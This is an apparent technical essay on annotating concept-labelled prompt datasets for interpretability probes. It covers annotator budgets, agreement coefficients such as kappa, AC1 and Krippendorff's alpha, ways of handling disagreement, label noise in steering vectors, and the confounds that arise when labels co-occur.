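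Dropping the items people disagreed on has a larger effect. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, had three to eight people label each of 27,854 clips of acted speech, with more than one emotion allowed. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient explained below, was 0.413. They then raised the minimum agreement for keeping a clip until alpha passed 0.667, a commonly recommended minimum. This left 14,182 clips with an alpha of 0.692. The filtering did not make the annotators more reliable, so anyone who labels new clips in the same way should expect an alpha nearer 0.41. Screening the annotators more strictly made little difference. Alpha was 0.40 in a pilot with an entry test that 24% of applicants passed, and 0.41 in the main study, where 56% passed.

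### More prompts or more people per prompt

With 3,000 judgements, a study can label 3,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts three times each. If annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently, a fifth of the single labels will be wrong, compared with about a tenth of the labels chosen by majority vote.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice for researchers who compare two models against human answers. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and used them to generate human labels and the answers of two models. Model A answered as people do, and model B did so with some errors added. They looked for the smallest number of judgements a statistical test needed to show that A was better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 judgements, with up to 500 raters per item.

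They scored the models with several metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model gives the most common human answer. Total variation compares the model's full distribution of answers with the human distribution, so a model should split 60/40 where people do. For each metric, the table shows the smallest sufficient budget and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

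| Source of the ratings | Accuracy: judgements | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgements | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

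When models were compared by accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five sources. More raters make the majority answer steadier, but with a fixed number of judgements they leave fewer items on which the models can differ. With 2,500 judgements on the toxicity data, model A beat model B in 86% of simulated runs when 2,500 comments had one rater each, and in 23% when ten comments had 250 raters each, presumably because the two models often tied.

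In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work as showing that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice is for capturing the range of opinion. To match a majority vote, they recommend adding items rather than raters.

The large rater numbers should not be taken as targets, because they leave too few items to test a probe well. A budget of 1,000 judgements with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, and 250 judgements with 240 raters covers one tweet. Eight comments can't represent the many ways of being toxic, so a probe that does well on them could fail on most others. The simulations also gave a different answer under another criterion, with the confidence intervals for total variation narrowest at one to eight raters per item. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only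 one way of adding errors and did not check the results by collecting new ratings.

The simulations also treated each rating as coming from a new person, whereas real annotators label many items. In the follow-up, Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. Ignoring the raters' identities made the results look more certain than they were. With 5,000 judgements from DICES, the p-value for a difference in accuracy (roughly, how often chance alone would produce one as large) was 0.019 without tracking raters and 0.045 with it. The toxicity ratings came from small groups who each labelled a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches multiplied the necessary budget by two to five.

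The follow-up also weakens the case for using one rater per item when accuracy is the metric. A single rater was still best on the toxicity data, but 40 raters per item were best on DICES and 100 on D3code.

Whether to relabel old examples or add new ones is a separate question for training data. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits with wrong labels deliberately added. The more wrong labels there were, the more relabelling helped compared with adding new examples.

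None of these experiments involved probes, so they don't establish how many people should label each prompt in a concept dataset. A reasonable compromise is to cover many varied prompts with two or three labellers each, and to have ten or more people label a random subset to show how divided they are.

### How similar are two sets of labels?

When annotators can mark several concepts for each prompt, two of them can partly agree. For example, one might mark fear and anger while the other marks only fear.

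Hamming agreement is the share of all available labels on which the two annotators made the same decision, including labels that neither applied. They differ only on anger, so with 5 available labels their agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. With 30 available labels, the same answers give an agreement of 29/30, or 0.97.

Jaccard similarity ignores shared blanks. It divides the number of labels that both marked by the number that at least one marked:

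$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here that is 1/2, or 0.50, however long the list is.

MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies Jaccard by 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels. In the example, one set contains the other, so MASI is 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.33. The factor reflects the idea that an annotator who adds a label contradicts a colleague less than one who replaces a label.

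Hamming agreement and Jaccard similarity can rank disagreements differently. With five possible labels, Hamming agreement is 0.60 when one annotator chooses {fear, anger} and another chooses {fear, sadness}, and also 0.60 when one chooses {fear} and the other {anger}. Jaccard similarity is 0.33 in the first case, where both annotators chose fear, and 0 in the second, where they had no label in common.

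Whether shared blanks should count as agreement depends on what a blank means. Menzner and Leidner use the example of a drawing that people can see as either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which animal it shows, but all agree that it isn't a horse, so adding animals to the list raises Hamming agreement without making anyone more reliable. In an engineer's checklist of aircraft defects, by contrast, a blank means that the engineer looked for the defect and did not find it. A prompt set with a separate yes/no question for each concept resembles the checklist. If annotators instead ticked boxes in a long list, they may never have considered most of the labels they left blank.

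If neither annotator marks any concept in a prompt, Jaccard is 0/0, so the researcher has to choose a value for both Jaccard and MASI. That choice can determine the agreement score when many prompts contain none of the concepts.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who mark prompts at random will still agree on many of them, especially if both rarely mark anything. Most agreement coefficients therefore have the form

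$$\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e},$$

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if agreement is no better than expected. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define *A*ₑ.

Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 prompts as threatening, and 3 of those prompts are the same. They agree on the 3 prompts that both marked and the 93 that neither marked, and disagree on the 4 that only one marked, so *A*ₒ is 96/100, or 0.96.

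The pooled-marginal baseline is how often two people would agree if each marked prompts at random at the overall rate *p*. Both say yes with probability *p*² and both say no with probability (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.05, the baseline is 0.905 and the coefficient is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.58. Scott's pi and Fleiss's kappa use this baseline. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate, but the two rates are equal here, so the result is the same. If one annotator marks far more prompts than the other, Cohen's kappa is higher than Scott's pi.

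Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets *A*ₑ to 0.5 for any yes/no label. Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.095 here. The last column of the table shows what each coefficient would be if the annotators had each marked five prompts with none in common, which would give a raw agreement of 0.90.

| Baseline | Expected agreement | Coefficient, 3 in common | Coefficient, none in common |
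|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled marginals | 0.905 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.095 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Two people who never agree that a prompt is threatening could thus have an AC1 of 0.89. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect" and 0.58 is "moderate". Landis and Koch devised these bands for kappa and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1.

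Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to answers that are sets of labels. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average distance between annotators' answers to the same prompt, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from all the answers. The distance can be 1 minus any of the similarities above. Unlike Fleiss's kappa, alpha also works when prompts have different numbers of annotators.

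In a small example, two annotators label three prompts. One labels the first prompt {fear, anger} and the other labels it {fear}. Both label the second {joy} and the third {anger}. The six answers form 15 pairs, and *D*ₑ is the average distance over those pairs.

| Distance | *D*ₒ | *D*ₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, 5 labels | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.80 |
| Hamming, 30 labels | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.80 |
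| Jaccard | 0.167 | 0.767 | 0.78 |
| MASI | 0.222 | 0.800 | 0.72 |

The 25 unused labels raise raw Hamming agreement but leave alpha unchanged, because they shrink both distances by the same factor. Changing the distance function, however, changes alpha for the same answers. Braylan and colleagues found that the acceptable level of alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function, so a threshold such as 0.667 means different things in different settings.

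### The dispute over chance correction

The pooled coefficient falls when a concept is rare, even if annotators make mistakes at the same rate. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who got 10% of their yes/no decisions wrong. Any two of them agree on 82% of decisions, however common the label is. The pooled coefficient was 0.63 for labels that applied to 50% of items and 0.52 for those that applied to 20%. By the same formula, it would be 0.25 for a label that applied to 5% of items.

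Supporters of AC1 see this as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports that Gwet traced the problem to kappa's formula for expected agreement. In the threat example, that formula puts chance agreement at 0.905, although two attentive readers who both leave a train timetable unmarked are not guessing. AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

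Critics, including Vach and Gerke, reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa and is not a corrected version of it. The clearest evidence comes from Menzner and Leidner's simulations of annotators who guess. When annotators marked a random 20% of items, their pooled coefficient was about zero, as it should be, but their PABAK was 0.36 and their AC1 was 0.53.

The pooled coefficient's fall for rare labels also partly reflects a real problem with the labels. Suppose 5 prompts in 100 are threatening, and each annotator gets 10% of decisions wrong. On average, an annotator marks 4.5 threatening prompts and 9.5 harmless ones as threats, so two thirds of the marks are wrong. A concept vector built from those prompts would mostly average harmless text. The pooled coefficient would be 0.25, which reflects this problem better than AC1, which would be 0.76.

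For most concept-labelled sets, the pooled coefficient is the better main figure because the researcher needs the marked prompts. PABAK or AC1 is easier to defend where confirming that something is absent matters as much as confirming that it is present, as on the aircraft checklist. Menzner and Leidner ask researchers to choose a baseline before seeing the results and to report at least one alternative, rather than recommending one baseline for every purpose.

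### How an overall figure hides an unusable label

A set with 20 concepts often comes with one agreement figure for all of them. Menzner and Leidner show exactly what such a figure averages when it rests on Hamming agreement. If *A*ⱼ is the coefficient for label *j* alone and *E*ⱼ is its expected agreement, the overall coefficient is

$$A=\frac{\sum_j w_j A_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=1-E_j.$$

The weights depend on the baseline. With pooled marginals, a label that annotators mark with frequency *p* has weight 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.50 when *p* is 50% and 0.095 when *p* is 5%. PABAK weights all labels equally, while AC1 uses *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives more weight to very rare and very common labels. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the version with pooled marginals equals Krippendorff's alpha with Hamming distance.

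Suppose a set has four labels with a prevalence of 30% and a pooled coefficient of 0.80 each. A fifth label, threat, has a prevalence of 5%, and annotators agree on it no better than chance, so its coefficient is 0. The overall figure is

$$\frac{4\times0.42\times0.80+0.095\times0}{4\times0.42+0.095}=0.76.$$

A reader would conclude that the set is reliable, although its threat labels are worthless. Calculating AC1 separately for each label doesn't reveal the problem either, because AC1 is higher for threat (0.90) than for each of the good labels (0.86).

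Menzner and Leidner report a real example in which three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 types of bias. With so few sentences, the example only illustrates the arithmetic. The overall coefficient was 0.23 with pooled marginals, 0.83 with PABAK and 0.90 with AC1. For single labels, the pooled coefficient ranged from 1.00 for faulty analogy to −0.13 for political bias. AC1 for cherry-picking was 0.80, even though only one annotator marked it, and only once.

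The annotators never used 20 of the 31 labels. Removing those labels lowered the overall AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, while the pooled coefficient stayed the same. Adding labels that never apply can therefore raise the overall AC1 or PABAK.

Positive agreement is a simpler measure that also exposes weak labels. It is twice the number of prompts that both annotators marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. In the threat example it is 6/10, or 0.60, while the same calculation for unmarked prompts gives 0.98. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) used positive agreement for 24 emotional and other qualities of Polish texts and reported 0.79 between two people. A language model also labelled the texts three times, and it was more consistent on labels that it marked more often, with a correlation of 0.80 between frequency and positive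 agreement. Random marking would produce part of that correlation, because two annotators who mark at random have a positive agreement about equal to the label's prevalence. Positive agreement should therefore appear beside the prevalence and a chance-corrected coefficient.

### What to report for each label

A report on the threat label from the example could look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
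| Prompts that both annotators labelled | 100, chosen at random |
| Share marked as threatening by each annotator | 5% and 5% |
| Prompts that both marked | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 0.96 |
| Agreement on presence, on absence | 0.60, 0.98 |
| Coefficient with pooled marginals | 0.58 (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.95) |
| Lowest possible value at this prevalence | −0.05 |
| AC1, for comparison | 0.96 (lowest possible 0.89) |

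The interval comes from a standard large-sample formula, which is rough with so few threats, but it shows that 100 prompts provide little information about a rare concept. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.70. James recommends confidence intervals for all agreement figures, because a single number suggests more precision than the data support. When a set has many annotators, researchers can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling the data. Menzner and Leidner add that the resampling has to account for who gave each label, because ignoring raters' identities can make results look too certain, as it did with DICES.

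The documentation should also say how the researchers assigned annotators to prompts, whether they fixed the list of labels beforehand, and whether annotators had to consider every label. They must record a missing answer as missing, because entering it as a "no" would create agreement or disagreement that never took place. If some labels exclude or contain others, the weighted average above is a poor summary, because it treats each label as a separate decision.

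### Why agreement does not establish validity

Annotators can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong if they share a mistake, such as taking "anger" to mean swearing. Braylan and colleagues note that a group of similar annotators may also miss problems that a more varied group would notice.

The Thai speech recordings allow a rough check of whether agreed labels are correct, because the researchers knew which emotion each actor had been told to perform. In the half of the clips that passed the agreement filter, the majority label differed from that emotion 23% of the time. Annotators often labelled frustration as anger or sadness. Some of the mismatches may have come from the acting rather than the labelling, but the annotators' agreement could not have revealed them.

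Annotators can also agree because they started from the same suggested labels. The two people in the Polish study corrected labels that a language model had already filled in, so any error both overlooked counted as agreement. When Langner and colleagues tested a version without the model's labels, agreement was only slightly lower, and labelling took about 50% longer.

Braylan and colleagues describe a common safeguard. After checking that annotators agree, researchers compare a sample of the agreed labels with what the definition was meant to capture. For a rare concept, the sample should include many prompts that everyone marked, because a random sample would consist almost entirely of prompts that no one marked.

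## What should be done with prompts on which annotators disagree?

What to do with a disputed prompt depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose two of three annotators label "Great, another delay. Exactly what I needed today." as angry. The third may have forgotten to tick the box, or may think the writer sounds resigned. A researcher should correct the label if the annotator forgot, but if the annotator read the prompt differently, there may be nothing to correct.

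### Why annotators disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_j+\delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here μ is the shared reading of the item, δ is how far this annotator's reading departs from it, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's general tendency (such as strictness), and σ covers passing influences such as fatigue.

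A slip, which the same person probably wouldn't repeat on another day, belongs to σ. Ambiguity belongs to β, as in Chew and colleagues' example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be what talks. Real differences belong to δ, as when two people consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One label per person isn't enough to tell a slip from a settled opinion, because both look like a single deviating answer.

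The model has no separate term for unclear guidelines, but they can cause much of the disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the three was only about 0.27 (Krippendorff's alpha). They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance for mixed cases, and relabelled the same texts. Agreement rose to 0.64. Having written the new rules themselves probably helped, but most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more under those rules.

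Annotation projects usually try to minimise disagreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this practice assumes a single correct answer and neglects cases where the judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible. The assumption affects the data, the models trained on it and their evaluation. But annotators also make mistakes, and a researcher who treats every unusual label as a legitimate perspective will keep those mistakes.

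### Separating errors from legitimate variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to judge their own labels later. The task, natural language inference, was to decide whether a statement is true, false or neither, given a premise. Four annotators labelled 500 items, choosing every label they found suitable and writing a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

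The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by this definition. The annotators no longer accepted 221 of their own reasons, but some of the labels those reasons supported still counted as valid because another annotator stood by a reason for the same label. Removing the errors raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 labels per item, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes the annotators would admit to.

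This definition of an error is debatable, though. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to be judged was that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked the statement as false and later rejected their own reason for doing so, while two colleagues accepted it. The label counts as an error even though half the group found it defensible. Annotators also read one another's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake.

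The error count also depends on how self-critical the annotators are. In a reanalysis, Chew and colleagues found that how often people rejected their own labels hardly varied between items but varied a lot between annotators. An annotator whose tendency to reject was one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting a label. They concluded that the disagreement reflects stable differences between people more than items that everyone finds difficult. This evidence is thin because it comes from only four annotators. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people can agree consistently because they use the same shortcut.

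A method that takes less work is to treat the labels with the fewest votes as likely errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels this way, and 42 of the 100 most suspicious were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers instead of the four annotators found 35. GPT-4, which also saw the annotators' written reasons, found 46, and ranking by how many of the other annotators accepted those reasons found 47. Even with the best method, more than half of the 100 most suspicious labels were still defended by an annotator who had chosen them. On a task like this one, a rule that deletes rare labels will probably remove more legitimate readings than mistakes.

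The first round took each annotator 26 hours, and the second took about 15 more. A concept study could reduce this work by rechecking only disputed prompts, although it would miss errors that all annotators make. *EVADE* (2025) explores another way, using language models to generate and check the reasons.

### Five ways to handle the judgements

Some disagreement will remain after improving the guidelines and correcting slips. The table shows five ways to treat a prompt that two of five annotators marked as angry.

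| Method | Result for anger | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | The minority's reading |
| Any label chosen by at least two people | Yes | The fact that most people disagreed |
| Soft label (the share who chose it) | 0.4 | Who chose it |
| One label per annotator | Yes, yes, no, no, no | Nothing, but there is no single answer to test against |
| Dropping the prompt | None | The prompt |

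With three annotators, majority vote and the two-person rule give the same result. With more annotators, the two-person rule becomes lax. If each annotator independently and wrongly marks anger on 5% of calm prompts, at least two will do so on 0.7% of those prompts with three annotators, 2.3% with five and 8.6% with ten. *GoEmotions* used this rule with five raters instead of three for its most disputed comments, so the standard was loosest for those comments.

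Soft labels keep the difference between a 3–2 split and a unanimous answer. To train a probe on a soft label *q*, a researcher can minimise

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

where *p* is the probability of anger that the probe predicts. For *q* = 0.4, this is the average loss over five copies of the prompt, two labelled "yes" and three "no". Soft labels and individual labels therefore produce the same probe unless the probe also receives information about who gave each label.

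A soft label from three people is imprecise, however. If half of all possible annotators would mark anger, the standard error of the observed share is 0.29 with three annotators and 0.16 with ten. A share of 0.4 also doesn't show whether everyone was unsure about the text or two groups confidently disagreed. Individual labels can reveal the difference if the same people label many prompts. Chew and colleagues recommend soft or individual labels where people really differ, but they did not test whether models trained on them do better.

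Researchers should store the individual labels in any case, because they can compute all the other versions from them.

### When a majority is more accurate than one person

The usual argument for majority voting assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose three annotators each label anger correctly 85% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.85³, or 0.614, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 0.325. The majority is therefore right 93.9% of the time.

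Annotators' errors on ambiguous prompts are correlated, because the same feature of the text misleads everyone. Suppose the researcher knows what each writer felt, 80% of prompts express it clearly, and 20% are deadpan jokes that most readers misunderstand. One annotator is still right 85% of the time overall, but combining annotators' votes helps much less than it would if their errors were independent.

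| Share of correct labels | Clear prompts | Ambiguous prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 40.7% | 88.0% |
| Majority of a very large group | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In this example, an annotator has a 15% chance of mislabelling a random prompt, but a 42% chance if a colleague has mislabelled it. A very large group does worse than one person because it reliably chooses the common misreading.

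The enISEAR descriptions of emotional events show the same problem in real data. The majority judgment of five readers was wrong about male writers 23.4% of the time. Given how often single readers were wrong, that figure would have been at most 13.5% if errors were independent and the texts equally difficult.

Some ambiguous prompts have no correct answer, even when most annotators choose the same label. Nakamura and colleagues found that language models agreed more with the majority label of three people than with those people individually, by an average of 0.08 in alpha. They point out that this doesn't make the majority labels more accurate, since voting can override a defensible minority reading.

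### How wrong labels limit a probe's score

A probe that detected anger perfectly would still appear to make mistakes wherever the test labels were wrong. Its measured accuracy could not exceed 85% with one of these annotators or 93.9% with three independent ones. For a probe with true accuracy *a* and labels with error rate *e*, where the two err independently, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

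A probe that is right 95% of the time would score 81.5% on labels that are 15% wrong. If a probe scored 92% on those labels, it would have to reproduce some of the annotators' errors, for example by treating swearing as anger.

The limit on AUROC can be much lower when the concept is rare. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a threat, and annotators mislabel 5% of the threats and 5% of the harmless prompts. Half of the prompts they mark as threats are then harmless. A perfect detector that gives all real threats one score and all harmless prompts a lower one would have a measured accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of only about 0.75. A researcher could easily mistake this low AUROC for a sign that the model represents threats weakly.

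### What happens when disputed prompts are dropped

Dropping disputed prompts removes many label errors, but it also makes the test easier. In the half of the political science tasks with higher human agreement, language models matched a given annotator's label on about 89% of texts where the other two annotators agreed, and on 66% where they disagreed. A test limited to agreed texts would produce only the higher figure.

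*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* shows how such filters can accumulate. It used only the *GoEmotions* comments with a single label that several raters agreed on, about 83% of the total. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B then chose each comment's emotion from a list, and the maps of emotion used activations only from comments the model classified correctly. The paper also dropped emotions with fewer than 100 correct classifications, which left 20 of the 28 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

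The published counts add up to only about 11,200 correctly classified comments for Gemma and 7,400 for Mistral, out of 58,009 in *GoEmotions*. Even admiration, a very common label in the dataset, was dropped for Mistral because the model classified only 47 such comments correctly. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B were left out entirely because they got too few comments right.

The study mapped the emotions by training a probe to separate each pair and treating the probe's accuracy as the distance between the two. The maps formed a rough V, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. They matched people's ratings of the pleasantness and intensity of emotion words better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

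The selected comments still support a narrower version of the broad finding, that when a comment clearly expresses one emotion and the model identifies it, the model's activations are arranged partly by pleasantness. The word ratings came from other people and another dataset, so selecting comments on which annotators agreed is unlikely to explain by itself why the activations match the ratings. However, the emotion in every selected comment was also the answer the model was about to give, so the map may show how the model arranges its answers as much as how it represents the emotions in the text.

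The results don't support other conclusions. Probes separated pairs of emotions with an average accuracy above 90% in Gemma, but that figure doesn't estimate their accuracy on ordinary comments. Accuracy was higher in Gemma than in Mistral, but the difference is hard to interpret because the models were tested on different comments and emotions. The maps don't include grief, pride or relief, and they can't show where mixed emotions lie because the filter removed them.

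The study's analysis of the misclassified comments suggests that the filter exaggerated the gaps between emotions. These comments tended to lie between the predicted and labelled emotions, much closer to the boundary than correctly classified comments. Some of them may express both emotions or have a wrong label. Asking several people to relabel them would help show whether the model made an error or detected a real mixture of emotions. A replication with LLaMA-3-70B found similar patterns, but it used the same selection, so it cannot show whether the filter exaggerated the gaps.

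Researchers can report results for agreed and disputed prompts separately instead of dropping the disputed ones. They can also calculate bounds on how common a concept is, as Nakamura and colleagues propose. If 300 of 1,000 prompts are clearly angry and 170 are ambiguous, the share of angry prompts lies between 30% and 47%. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the ambiguous prompts are angry.

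### Wrong labels in the training data

Random label errors can do less damage in training than in testing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built each vector from 800 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not. The researchers then swapped the labels in a growing share of the pairs and measured how strongly the vector still moved the model towards the behaviour. Swapping labels in 10% to 20% of the pairs did little harm, but beyond 20% the steering effect clearly weakened for most behaviours.

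The vector mainly became shorter and kept nearly the same direction. The reason is that a swapped pair contributes the same difference with the opposite sign. If the correct vector is *d* and a random fraction ε of the pairs is swapped, the expected result is

$$(1-\varepsilon)d-\varepsilon d=(1-2\varepsilon)d.$$

If 20% of the pairs are swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and if 40% are swapped, it keeps only 20%. A researcher can recover most of the effect by adjusting the steering strength afterwards. If the vector is used as a probe, its length doesn't affect the AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

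Systematic errors are more harmful because they change the vector's direction. When Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector moved towards that behaviour and sometimes induced it. Annotators who mistake swearing for anger would have a similar effect, and adjusting the vector's strength would not correct it. Anderson and colleagues also tried an averaging method that gives less weight to outlying examples. It repaired much of the damage from random swaps, but it was unreliable when the two behaviours had similar vectors, and in one case it moved the vector further towards the wrong behaviour. Human annotators tend to confuse similar concepts, such as anger and annoyance, so the case of similar vectors is probably more relevant to their errors.

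Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in their datasets and kept the test labels clean. At every level of error, probes on sparse autoencoder features did no better on average than ordinary probes, although a probe limited to a few meaningful features might be expected to have less room to fit wrong labels. The flips were random, so the experiment doesn't show how mistakes that annotators share would affect either kind of probe.

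Kantamneni and colleagues also found errors that were already in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sparse autoencoder feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the original labels. If that majority was right, a perfect grammar detector would score only 75% on the original labels. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may have made some mistakes.

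The single feature, a probe on 128 features and an ordinary probe all matched the models' majority answer about as often as the original labels did. On the sentences whose labels seemed wrong, the single feature did best and the ordinary probe worst, presumably because the ordinary probe had more freedom to learn the errors. But an ordinary probe could also detect suspicious labels, so finding them did not require a sparse autoencoder. People should recheck any flagged label before changing it, because a probe can also contradict a correct label.

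### Are models less stable on texts that divide people?

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change more easily on texts that people disagree about. They split their instructions into six parts, such as a definition, classification rules and a request to reason step by step. Including or omitting each part gave 64 versions, which they ran on all 1,400 texts with seven open-weight models. A model's instability on a text is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of versions for which it answers "yes". This is 0 when the model gives the same answer for every version and 0.5 when its answers split evenly.

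The table gives average results for four of the models on the seven tasks with higher human agreement.

| Model | Instability where people agreed | Instability where people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 |

For scale, a model would score 0.165 if, on every text, about 9% of the versions gave the minority answer. Six of the seven models were significantly less stable on texts on which annotators disagreed, in both the higher- and lower-agreement tasks. The seventh, Mistral 7B, was highly unstable on both kinds of text, with no significant difference between them.

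The experiment varied only the instructions, so it does not show what happens when the text itself is reworded. It also measured the models' answers, not their activations. Because people and models worked from the same instructions, a vague rule could have caused both kinds of disagreement even where the text was clear.

Running a model several times is a less dependable way to find ambiguous texts. When Nakamura and colleagues ran the same instructions ten times with random sampling, only three of the seven models changed their answers significantly more often on texts that divided people. Disagreement between models was more informative. Across 13 models, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people agreed and 0.250 where they disagreed, on the same 0-to-0.5 scale and for the higher-agreement tasks. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using this disagreement to choose which texts people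 should review. A concept study could use it to assign extra annotators to the prompts most likely to need them, and also have annotators check a random sample to catch prompts on which all the models make the same mistake.

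## What goes wrong when labels tend to occur together?

A probe for one concept can instead detect another that usually occurs with it, even when every label is correct. For example, angry prompts often contain threats, so a probe that detects threats can also score fairly well at detecting anger. Unlabelled cues in wording or format can cause the same problem, but when the other concept has its own labels, a researcher can measure its influence.

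### A threat detector that passes for an anger detector

Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are angry, and the labels for anger and threat combine as follows.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Calm | 40 | 760 | 800 |

A probe that detects threats perfectly, and nothing else, matches the anger label on the 160 angry threats and the 760 prompts with neither concept. It is therefore 92% accurate on anger, compared with 80% for always answering "calm".

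Its AUROC is also high. An angry prompt scores above a calm one when only the angry one contains a threat, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. They tie when both or neither contain a threat, which happens with probability 0.23. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.23 / 2 = 0.875.

However, the detector gives the same score to all 200 prompts that contain threats, so its AUROC for anger among them is exactly 0.5. The same is true among the 800 prompts without threats. Its apparent ability to detect anger therefore comes entirely from the overlap between the labels.

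The overlap also distorts concept vectors. Suppose the model represents the two concepts separately, so that anger adds a vector **a** to the activations and a threat adds a vector **t**, with **a** and **t** equally long and at right angles. The angry prompts then average **a** + 0.8**t** and the calm ones 0.05**t**. The difference, which a researcher would call the anger vector, is **a** + 0.75**t**. The amount of **t** in it is

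$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{angry})-P(\text{threat}\mid\text{calm}).$$

By the same calculation, the threat vector is **t** + 0.75**a**. The two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.96, although **a** and **t** have a cosine of 0. Two nearly identical concept vectors may therefore reflect how researchers collected the prompts rather than how the model represents the concepts.

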